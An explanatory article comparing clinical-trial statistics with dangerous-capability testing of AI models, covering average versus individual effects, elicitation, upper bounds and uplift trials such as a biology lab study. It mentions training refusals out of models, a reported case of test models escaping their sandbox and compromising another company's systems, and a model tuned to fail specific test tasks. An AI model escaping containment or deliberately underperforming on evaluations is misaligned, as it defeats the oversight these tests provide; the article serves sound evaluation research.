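# Average treatment effects and upper-bound capability estimates in AI safety testing

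## What drug trials estimate and what dangerous-capability tests look for

A clinical trial is an experiment on people that estimates what a medical treatment does. In the usual design, researchers assign volunteers at random to the treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, then follow both groups. The main result is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. A dangerous-capability test is an experiment on an AI model. Testers check whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They try to find the most the model can do, because anyone who means to misuse it will try to find that too.

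Drug trials and dangerous-capability tests both inform decisions about releasing a product. How far the statistics of drug trials can be applied to AI depends on what each kind of test measures.

### Potential outcomes and the average treatment effect

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment on a person by comparing two potential outcomes: Y(1), what would happen with the treatment, and Y(0), what would happen without it. *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks* (2025) traces the idea to Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments and Rubin's 1974 extension of it to observational studies.

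The standard illustration comes from *Causal Inference*, a textbook for health and social scientists by Hernán and Robins (2020). Zeus receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Without it he would have lived, so the transplant killed him. Hera also receives a transplant and survives, but she would have survived without it, so it had no effect on her survival. Because Zeus had the transplant, nobody can ever observe what would have happened to him without it. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986.

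Researchers get round it by averaging. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between the outcomes a population would have with a treatment and without it:

ATE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Here E means the average over the population. The two expressions are equal because a difference of averages is the same as an average of differences, and this equality makes trials possible. Random assignment makes the treated group a fair sample of Y(1) and the control group a fair sample of Y(0), so researchers can estimate each average from different people without seeing both outcomes in any one person.

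A trial's average effect does not show how each person's outcome with treatment compares with their outcome without it. Hernán and Robins give both potential outcomes for all 20 members of Zeus's family. Ten would die with a transplant and ten without, so the average effect is zero, yet the transplant kills six of them and saves six others. Even a well-run trial in that family would find only that half die either way, which is consistent with the transplant harming any share of them from none to half. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) points out that even a randomised trial cannot identify the probability that a person benefits without strong, untestable assumptions.

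Hernán and Robins also spell out the assumption that there is only one version of the treatment. If Zeus would live under the surgeon Asclepios but die under the surgeon Hygieia, the effect of a heart transplant on Zeus is undefined until someone specifies the surgeon. Access to a language model has as many versions as there are ways of using one. A trial can average over the versions its participants happen to adopt, while a dangerous-capability test is closer to a search for the most effective version.

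### Trial phases and rare harms

Drug developers test in stages, and *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the typical size of each. Phase 1 tests how much of the drug the body can tolerate, in 20 to 100 people over several months. Cancer researchers in particular look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose at which the chance of unacceptable toxicity stays at or below a chosen target. Phase 2 tests efficacy and side effects in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. Researchers design it to show whether the drug offers a benefit, but it also supplies most of the safety data. Phase 4 follows several thousand patients after approval.

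Those numbers are too small to find rare harms, and regulators know it. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common standards for drug regulators. Its *Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. For these drugs, the ICH anticipates that about 1,500 people will be treated in all, with 300 to 600 of them followed for six months and 100 for a year. It expects developers to characterise short-term events that affect about 1 patient in 100, but not events rarer than about 1 in 1,000.

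Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had received at least one dose of each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved them between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case among 1,787 people is about 16%, and a single case would hardly show whether the drug caused it. The overall median has fallen from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 since 2017. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials made one adequate trial plus confirmatory evidence the agency's default, replacing the customary two trials (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). This may further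 reduce the data collected before approval, though a second trial can still serve as the confirmatory evidence.

Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that an average safety effect can also mask large differences between subgroups, so a harm confined to one group of patients may not be visible in the average.

Regulators accept this because they approve a drug for particular uses and continue to monitor it afterwards. FDA's *Guidance for Industry* bases the approval decision on the balance of benefits and risks "within the conditions specified in the product labeling". The agency expects that a much larger population may then take the drug in settings unlike the trials, and it relies on pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines in use, to detect many rare harms.

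### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine has a distinction between what a treatment can do and what it usually does, which resembles the one AI testers need. It goes back to *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (Schwartz and Lellouch, 1967), which gives the example of a drug that might make a tumour more sensitive to radiotherapy, and which patients must take for 30 days before the radiotherapy starts. A researcher who wants to know whether the drug sensitises tumours should make the comparison group wait 30 days too, so that the drug is the only difference. A doctor choosing between the two treatments wants a comparison with immediate radiotherapy, because in practice patients who weren't taking the drug would have no reason to wait. No two-arm trial can answer both questions. Schwartz and Lellouch called the first design explanatory and the second pragmatic.

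Later writers associated explanatory trials with efficacy and pragmatic trials with effectiveness. According to *Making trials matter*, efficacy is about whether an intervention can work, and effectiveness is about whether it does work in normal practice. Most trials fall between the two, and *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* describes a 2009 tool that scores a trial on ten scales, including the practitioners' expertise and how closely researchers monitor compliance.

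Explanatory trials have several features that would be familiar to capability testers. According to *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, researchers give the highest safe dose, choose patients with room to respond, often exclude people who take their medicine erratically, and work in settings where staff have control. Some also analyse only the patients who complied, to estimate the largest effect the treatment can achieve.

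The resemblance is limited, however. Researchers running a drug trial fix one protocol in advance and report the mean result over the patients who went through it. Good conditions raise that mean, but the researchers don't try hundreds of protocols to find the one that produces the most extreme response in any patient. A drug company that did this and reported only that protocol would have to justify the omission.

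### Dangerous-capability tests and elicitation

A dangerous-capability test requires a similar kind of search. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. The actor matters because a novice, a trained biologist and a state laboratory start with different skills and equipment, so the same model gives each of them a different amount of help in causing the same harm. Testers use the term "threat actor" for the person or group whose misuse a test is meant to represent.

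Safety decisions depend on the most capable use of a model because threat actors don't follow the developer's rules. Drug approval concerns patients who take a drug as directed, whereas a misuse test concerns people who do what the developer forbids and have time to look for whatever works. One success can also be enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, without an average across test runs. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had found a way out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The share of test runs that end this way still matters for some purposes.

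What a model achieves depends heavily on how people use it, and the CSIS article lists prompts, tools, surrounding software, time and the user's expertise among the causes. Elicitation is the work done to draw out a model's full ability. The main means are these:

- **Prompts.** Testers reword instructions, add worked examples, or have the model reason step by step before it answers.
- **Tools and scaffolding.** Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it run commands, browse, and keep track of a long task.
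- **Repeated attempts.** If one attempt succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent, 100 attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This helps only a user who can tell which attempt worked and can afford the failures, which is more often true of hacking than of laboratory biology.
- **Further training.** Fine-tuning on a modest set of examples can teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and persist.
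- **Versions trained not to refuse.** A model that declines a harmful request may still have the ability to carry it out. Testers can train the refusals away, or the developer can supply a version without them.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explained in its March 2024 guidelines why testers should actively elicit abilities that a model doesn't show by default. Thieves, the developer's own employees or, if the developer publishes the model, anyone might fine-tune it. Even if nobody can fine-tune it, a large number of users will try many approaches, and METR considers it "hard to upper-bound" what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of the ability, and active elicitation makes this less likely to succeed.

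METR proposes a procedure that would be unacceptable in a drug trial. Testers improve the model's setup on practice tasks, run it on separate test tasks, and then identify which failures are spurious. A failure is spurious if, for example, a bug cut off the instructions, the model refused on ethical grounds, or it stopped with plenty of budget left. In these cases, testers may fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Failures with no obvious fix, such as muddled reasoning about a hard technical concept, still count as failures if work on the practice tasks has not resolved them.

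Drug regulators learned to forbid this kind of discretion. In a trial of the drug anturane after heart attacks, the investigators left some patients out of the results they sent to the FDA, and when a reanalysis put those patients back, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. But the investigators were estimating an average, which selective exclusion biases. METR is trying to estimate what the model could do with moderate further effort, and a failure caused by a truncated prompt is no evidence about that. Counting a refusal as a success may still overstate the model's ability, because it assumes the model would have finished the task had it agreed to start. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

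### Four quantities

Suppose testers worry that a model can break into a certain kind of server, so they build a safe copy to test it on. They could measure at least four things.

| Quantity | Notation | Question about the server |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect over people | ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] | How much does access to the model raise people's chance of breaking in, on average? |
| Event rate over runs | p = Pr(event in one run) | With this prompt and these tools, in what share of runs does the model break in? |
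| High quantile over users or queries | Q(0.99), the value that 99% of users or queries do not exceed | How much does the user at the 99th percentile gain? |
| Maximum over elicitation methods | C(B) = the largest s(m) among methods m that cost at most B | What success rate can the best method reach within three months' work by an expert team? |

In the last row, s(m) is the model's true success rate under method m, and B is the elicitation budget, meaning the skill, time, money, computing power and model access allowed for elicitation. C(B) is the attainable capability, the best performance a model can reach on a task within B. It never falls as B grows, because a team with a larger budget can still use any method a smaller budget allows. C(B) means little unless B is stated, because with unlimited help a tester could write the solution into the prompt.

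An evaluator can in principle estimate the mean effect, the event rate and the quantile by drawing a random sample of people, runs or queries and using ordinary statistics. Elicitation methods have no comparable population to sample from. Nobody can draw a prompt at random from all the prompts an expert team might think of in three months. An evaluator could recruit fifty teams and treat their results as a sample, but that yields a distribution over teams, and the best method may be one that none of the fifty found.

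The missing outcome is a problem again for quantiles over users. The gain of the user at the 99th percentile depends on both of each user's potential outcomes, but a trial observes only one, so it can usually only put bounds on that gain. *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (2024) is part of a literature on narrowing these bounds. Quantiles over queries are easier to estimate because a tester can put the same query to a model a thousand times, whereas a trial can't rerun the same person under identical conditions. The repeated answers let the tester estimate the query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested for.

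Two models can have the same average effect but help users in different ways. In an invented example, people attempt a hard task once, and 10 in 100 succeed without a model. Model A raises every user's chance of success from 10% to 12%. Model B takes 2 users in 100 from certain failure to certain success and has no effect on the other 98, of whom 10 would succeed and 88 would fail either way. Both models have an average effect of 2 percentage points.

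The models also produce the same trial data, with success rates of 10% in the control group and 12% in the treated group, so a trial with one attempt per participant could not distinguish them, however many people took part. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) criticises the average effect on the same grounds in the evaluation of social programmes, and *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) adds that different distributions of effects with the same average can call for different policies.

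If every user tries once and every success does equal harm, the average is the right number to look at, and both models add 20 successes per 1,000 users. But if each user makes 20 independent attempts, Model A raises a user's chance of succeeding at least once only from 88% to 92%. It mostly saves time for people who would have succeeded anyway, whereas the 2% of users helped by Model B would never have succeeded without it. Model B's effect is zero at the median and at the 98th percentile, but 100 percentage points at the 99th. *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles* recommends quantiles partly because extreme individual effects disturb them less than they disturb averages. That is useful in most fields, but it is a drawback when the extreme users are the people to worry about.

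Suppose those two users succeeded because they broke the task into small steps that the model could handle one at a time, and that anyone could copy this method. Model B's attainable capability would then be close to 100% for any budget that covers a little instruction, but the trial's estimate would still be 2 points.

### Two meanings of "upper bound"

In AI safety testing, "upper bound" has two meanings, and confusing them can make a model look safer than the tests have shown it to be.

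Statisticians usually use "upper bound" to mean an upper confidence limit, the top of a confidence interval for a rate or a mean. ICH gives the example of 100 patients who take a drug for a year with no serious adverse events, which provides reasonable assurance that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3%. If the true rate were 3%, the probability of seeing no events in 100 patients would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. Similarly, 100 failed runs at the test server give a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the success rate, and 10,000 failed runs would give a limit of about 0.03%.

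That limit covers only sampling error, the chance variation between runs with the same prompt and tools. ICH specifies that its 100 patients take the drug at the doses intended for clinical use, and doctors would not apply the 3% to overdoses. The equivalent mistake is easier to make with a model, because prompts have no measure of strength comparable to a dose. The success rate might be 0.01% under the prompt the testers used and 60% under one they never tried.

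The attainable capability C(B) is an upper bound in another sense, because it is the highest success rate that any method within the budget can reach. A genuine success by one of these methods shows that the model can do the task within the budget. A failure shows only that one method did not work that time, and the weight of repeated failures as evidence depends on how good the search for methods was. The true success rate of the best method found so far therefore approaches C(B) from below, and testers who stop searching early leave a gap. Testing that leaves a model's measured performance below its attainable capability is called under-elicitation. Running the same prompt more times narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce this gap.

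A method's measured success rate can be higher than its true rate. Suppose 20 methods each have a true success rate of 10%, and testers run each one 50 times. About seven times in ten, the best of the 20 will score 18% or more through luck alone. Testers who want a success rate should rerun the best-scoring method and report the new result. They also need to check that the successes are real. METR asks evaluators to look for lucky guesses on very hard tasks and for solutions the model had memorised from its training data.

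## Randomised trials of people working with AI

An uplift trial tests an AI model using the randomised design of a drug trial. A random half of the volunteers get access to the model, and researchers compare the two groups' success rates on the same task. Unlike a test of the model alone, an uplift trial measures whether people can use the model's answers to complete the task.

### The Active Site trial

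*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial tested whether language models help novices with reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The paper describes the trial as the largest public one of its kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-six could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers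 that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before randomisation.

The trial had five tasks: accurate pipetting, keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assembling two pieces of circular DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, and completing all three was the trial's main outcome. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

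Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The table gives the results for each task. The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the success rate without them, so a value above 1 means that people with models succeeded more often.

| Outcome | Difference in percentage points (95% CI) | Risk ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
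| Core sequence | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Cell culture came closest to a clear effect, with 68.8% of participants succeeding with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). The second comparison is less reliable because people stopped attending after randomisation, so the two groups of regular attenders may differ in ways other than model access. The analysis also did not correct for testing several tasks.

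The trial had much less statistical power than its designers had intended. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had forecast 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Its P value of 0.759 for that outcome is therefore poor evidence that the models did not help.

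The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. The model shares information between tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, it gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This means there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The probability that language models help at all with such a task is about 85% under the same analysis.

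The figure 2.62 appears twice in these results by coincidence. In the table, it is the upper confidence limit for the core sequence, based on nine completions. In the pooled analysis, it is the upper limit for a hypothetical further task, based on all five tasks. The pooled analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Hong and colleagues conclude that an average uplift above about 2.6 times is unlikely. That conclusion depends on the tasks being similar enough to pool, since the separate results for virus production and RNA measurement are compatible with ratios of 3.3 and 4.4. All of these upper limits apply to average uplift, and the attainable capability could be well above them.

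The models seem to have helped people get further even when they did not finish. The researchers split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached each step except the final one in molecular cloning. In RNA measurement, 18.2% of the model group reached a preset milestone, against 9.2% of the internet group, and in cell culture the figures were 75.3% and 64.5%. The estimated probability that models helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. The lead in 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead in a task tends to persist. The eight-week trial was too short to tell whether someone with more time could have turned this progress into a finished virus.

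### Why test people as well as models

Before the trial, models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests, including a demanding one on virology. Forecasters expected a large effect in the laboratory, as those scores alone might suggest, but they were wrong about both the effect and the control group's results. For participants with only the internet, cell culture was much easier than the trial's designers had assumed, while cloning and virus production were harder.

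Records of participants' activity help explain the gap. In molecular cloning, models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

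Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for uplift trials in general. They point out that red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, usually ends once the harmful text appears, so testers don't learn whether a user could act on the text or could have done the same with a search engine. The control group in an uplift trial directly measures what people can do without the model. Five people in the Active Site trial completed the core sequence without any AI, so a test that credited the model with every success in the AI group would have overstated the model's effect.

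Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between test scores and laboratory results, with opposite implications for safety. Written tests may measure the wrong thing, since knowing a protocol is different from having the manual skill to carry it out. If so, the model-only tests overstate the danger. Alternatively, the participants may have been poor at getting help from the models, in which case the trial understates what someone better at using them could do, a form of under-elicitation.

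Some evidence supports the second explanation. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells is partly a visual task. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. People who used the models more did not do significantly better in cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. But their estimate is very imprecise. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). The amount of use is also a poor measure of dose, because a participant whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help.

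Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

### How many people did the models help?

Researchers observe each participant in a trial either with the model or without it. For a task with a yes-or-no outcome, every participant belongs to one of four groups. The letters in this table stand for the share of participants in each group.

| | Would succeed without the model | Would fail without the model |
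|---|---|---|
| **Would succeed with the model** | a | h |
| **Would fail with the model** | d | n |

A safety tester worries most about the people in group h, because they succeed only if they have the model. The people in group d fail with the model but would succeed without it, perhaps because it misleads them.

Everyone who succeeds in the model group belongs to a or h, and everyone who succeeds in the internet group belongs to a or d. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so, ignoring sampling error, the core sequence gives two equations:

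a + h = 5.2%

a + d = 6.6%

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. Subtracting one from the other gives the average effect, h − d = −1.4%. But h, the share of people who succeed only with the model, could be anywhere from 0% to 5.2%, because a is unknown. If a is 5.2%, then h is zero and the models enabled nobody. If a is zero, then h is 5.2%, so everyone who succeeded with a model needed it, and another 6.6% of participants would have succeeded only without one. Every value in between fits the data equally well.

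The general formula, with p₁ for the success rate with the model and p₀ for the rate without it, is:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

For cell culture, the average gain of 13.6 percentage points could mean that the models helped about 14% of people and harmed none, that they helped about 45% and harmed about 31%, or anything in between.

A larger trial would estimate p₁ and p₀ more precisely, but the gap between the bounds on h would remain. In a trial this small, sampling error widens that gap. The 95% confidence interval for 4 successes among 77 people extends to about 13%, so the upper bound on h could also be that high.

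An evaluator could narrow the range by assuming that access to a model never makes anyone fail, in which case d is zero and h equals the average effect. That assumption is hard to defend when models were recommending the wrong DNA fragments to people who could not recognise the mistake. Some medical trials avoid this problem by giving each patient both treatments in turn. That would not work here, because a novice who has learned to grow cells with a model's help can't unlearn it for the second half of the study.

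Subgroup analysis is the usual way to look for people who benefit more than average. Hong and colleagues ran one for cell culture, the only task with enough successes. They found no significant evidence that the models' effect depended on nonverbal reasoning (P = 0.90), prior biology experience (P = 0.27), prior experience with language models (P = 0.12) or use of YouTube (P = 0.38). People with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed in both groups, to about the same degree.

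These tests had little power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for uplift trials, warns that detecting a difference in effect between subgroups takes roughly four times as many people as detecting the main effect, and the Active Site trial had too few people even for the main effect. Its estimates are compatible with language models being anywhere from much less useful to slightly more useful for people with prior experience of them than for people without it. A subgroup analysis also requires researchers to guess in advance what successful users have in common, so it would miss success that came from something that happened during the trial, such as a lucky line of questioning in the third week.

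The guidelines also call for reporting the range or variance of individual effects, but a trial like Active Site's can only put bounds on these.

### Quantile treatment effects

If the concern is about the most successful users, it may seem natural to compare the top of one group with the top of the other. This is what a quantile treatment effect does. It is the difference between the value at a given percentile of the outcomes with treatment and the value at the same percentile without it:

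QTE(q) = Q₁(q) − Q₀(q)

Here Q₁ and Q₀ are the quantiles with and without treatment. In the Active Site trial, half of the model group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45, so the quantile treatment effect at the median was about 14 days. The average gain was about six days, counting people who never succeeded as taking until the end of the study.

Quantile effects show whether a treatment moves the top of the distribution more than the middle, which an average does not show. But the median person in one group is a different person from the median person in the other, so the 14-day difference between the medians need not be the time that anyone saved. Suppose three people would score 10, 50 and 90 without a model, and 90, 10 and 50 with one. The three scores are the same in both cases, so the quantile treatment effect is zero at every percentile,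 even though the first person gained 80 points and the other two lost 40 each.

A quantile treatment effect equals the effect on individuals only if the treatment leaves everyone's rank unchanged, so that the best performers without the model are also the best with it. This assumption is questionable for misuse, because one of the main fears about language models is that they could help novices overtake people who used to be more capable.

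Quantile treatment effects are of little use for yes-or-no outcomes, because the two groups' completion rates already determine them. In the core sequence, the effect is zero at the 93rd percentile, where both groups fail, and at the 95th, where both succeed. At the 94th, the internet group succeeds and the model group fails.

Sample size is also a problem, because 77 people have only about a 54% chance of including anyone from the top 1% of the population they come from. Even a precise estimate of the 99th percentile would describe only people like those in the trial, using the models in the ways they thought of that summer.

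### Stand-ins for threat actors

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Hong is also an author of this paper. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised, with a median of 110 participants. Seven aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse. The researchers tried to recruit more people from AI companies, but only one interviewee worked at one, so the paper contains little information about how companies run their own trials.

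The interviewees' main worry about recruitment was that nobody can enrol the people of greatest interest. A trial about bioterrorism has to use students or professionals as stand-ins, who have different motives and work under different constraints. The Active Site participants were paid by the hour, could not study outside the sessions and could not email anyone for advice. Someone who wanted to make a weapon could study at any time, email people for advice and keep trying for years. They would also have to obtain materials and equip a laboratory, which the trial provided. It is therefore hard to tell whether using stand-ins biases the result upwards or downwards.

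Researchers have no sample of threat actors to check their results against. Drug trials also enrol unrepresentative patients, but they usually include some of the people who will take the drug, and later studies can include more.

A second group of concerns is that people get better at using AI over time. One interviewee expected little uplift for a complete novice who has never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another said that safety teams often want to know how people would perform with a model several years after its launch, once they are much better at using it, while a trial measures what they can do now.

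A little arithmetic shows how far apart those two answers can be. Suppose novices use a model in only two ways. With the common method 5% of them succeed, and with a better method 40% do. If one user in 20 has discovered the better method, the average success rate is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%

which is almost the same as the internet group's rate in the Active Site trial. If four users in five have learned it a few years later, the rate becomes

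0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%

The average effect can approach the attainable capability as knowledge of the best method spreads, without any change to the model. If the model's weights are public, no one can recall it when that happens.

The models being studied also change. Participants in the Active Site trial gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, and the trial ended on 22 August, so it estimates the effect of a changing set of models. Hong and colleagues published the results six months later. One of the interviewees described a model that began to refuse more requests, under the same name, while their team was still planning a study of it.

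Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to keep up, which is to predict the uplift of a new model from its scores on standard tests:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and the β coefficients come from earlier trials. Developers would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold. Estimating the coefficients requires enough comparable trials, and most of that data doesn't exist yet. The Active Site result also gives reason to doubt that the relationship between test scores and laboratory success is simple.

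Paskov and colleagues also report a limit that choosing different participants would not remove. To be practical, a study can test only one or a few routes to the harmful outcome, so finding no uplift on those routes does not rule out uplift on others.

### Trying to rule out uplift

A conventional trial tries to show that a treatment has an effect. When it fails to show one, the explanation may be that the effect is small or that the trial was. Medicine has a design for the opposite purpose. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers try to show that a new drug is no worse than an existing one by more than a margin they set in advance. An uplift trial could borrow the idea and try to show that access to a model raises the success rate by less than a margin δ. The hypothesis to reject would be

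p₁ − p₀ ≥ δ

and the trial would succeed if the upper confidence limit for p₁ − p₀ fell below δ.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that trials finding no significant uplift use equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies within bounds fixed beforehand. They also argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so uplift trials should guard against false negatives more than false positives, the reverse of usual practice in behavioural science. They suggest planning for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase in performance, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

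The Active Site researchers set no such margin, and whether the trial passed would have depended on the one they chose. The confidence interval for the core sequence excludes a fivefold increase but includes a doubling. Its upper limit is 6.9 percentage points, so the trial would have passed with a margin of 10 points and failed with a margin of 5.

Small margins require large trials. Suppose the true success rate is 6% in both groups, the researchers accept a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model whose uplift is exactly δ, and they want a 95% chance of clearing a model with no uplift. The standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

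n ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² × 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / δ²

This requires about 490 people per group for a margin of 5 percentage points, 3,050 for 2 points and 12,200 for 1 point. Active Site's trial had about 77 people per group, and each person used a laboratory bench for eight weeks. If 1,000 people attempted the task, a margin of 2 points would still allow almost 20 additional successes, which might be tolerable for fraud but not for a pandemic virus.

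A margin expressed as a ratio looks more stable than it is. A fivefold increase would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to 33%, but would raise a rate of 0.1% to only 0.5%. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite as soon as one person succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat that case as a warning that calls for the highest scrutiny, but in a small trial one success could also be due to chance in who was assigned to which group.

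The effect of a strict significance threshold also depends on the trial's design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends P < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. In a conventional uplift trial, this threshold raises the chance of missing a dangerous model, which is the error Vaccaro and colleagues want to avoid. A non-inferiority trial tests the claim that uplift is small, so the same threshold makes it harder to declare a model safe.

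Trials meant to show that two groups do not differ have a well-known weakness in medicine, and it would be worse in uplift trials. Careless work tends to make the groups look alike. If patients skip their pills, for example, a useless drug can seem as good as a working one. In a conventional trial, researchers have a reason to avoid carelessness because it can produce a null result that nobody wants. In an uplift trial, participants who drop out, lose interest or barely open the model also push the difference towards zero, but a developer hoping to release the model would like that result. A company could pass such a trial by recruiting people who were bad at prompting.

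Suppose a trial with thousands of diligent participants establishes that average uplift is below 2 percentage points over a base rate of 6%. By the bounds derived above, up to 8% of participants could be people who succeed only with the model, offset by others who fail only because it misleads them. The trial would rule out a large average effect in that population, but a method that few of the participants used could still have a large effect.

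### Trained users and expert help

The obvious remedy is to recruit people who already use models well, or to train participants to do so. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers vary the factors likely to increase uplift, including training, supporting software, the computing power a model may spend on each answer, fine-tuning, and the chance to learn through repeated use. A trial could give half of the model group four hours of instruction and the other half four weeks. If the half with four weeks did much better, that would be direct evidence that ordinary users under-elicit the model.

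Researchers need to distinguish participants' skill with models from their skill in biology. Experienced biologists might get far more out of a model than novices because they can spot its mistakes, but they would also succeed more often without it, so their uplift could be smaller even if their absolute success rate was higher. A trial with experts is appropriate for studying expert threat actors, but it can't replace a trial with novices.

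Training participants makes the estimate more relevant to misuse, but the result is still a mean over people who have taken a particular course. It will be close to the attainable capability only if the course teaches something near the best method and most participants can carry it out. Both conditions may hold, but a trial's results don't show whether either does.

Another option is to put an expert in the model group, who would write the prompts, check the answers and pass instructions to the novice. This would probably raise the success rate, but part of the increase would come from the expert. *Principles and Guidelines* advises that the groups should differ only in access to AI, and warns against combining that access with extra training. The control group would therefore need an equally knowledgeable expert who could use only the internet. The trial would then estimate what the model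 adds for a novice with an expert adviser. This estimate is useful if the threat actor is a well-funded group, but much less useful if it is a person working alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a third group in which the model works alone, to show whether people contribute anything beyond passing on its output. This is easy to arrange for hacking, where a model can run commands itself, but much harder for cell culture, where a person has to do the lab work.

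Having experts work before the trial begins may be more promising. They could spend weeks finding and testing the best prompts and tools, then package them for novices to follow. A method would spread in a similar way in practice, since one skilled person can publish a guide that thousands of others use. Preparing the method in advance also gives the trial a well-defined treatment, much as an explanatory drug trial fixes the dose and schedule. The trial would measure how well people can carry out the best method the experts had found, and the search for that method would be a separate experiment on the model.

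## Experiments that search for a model's best performance

Testers call the search for a model's best performance an elicitation experiment. They try many ways of running the model on practice tasks, keep the one that works best, and then test it on tasks they have not used.

### The steps of an elicitation experiment

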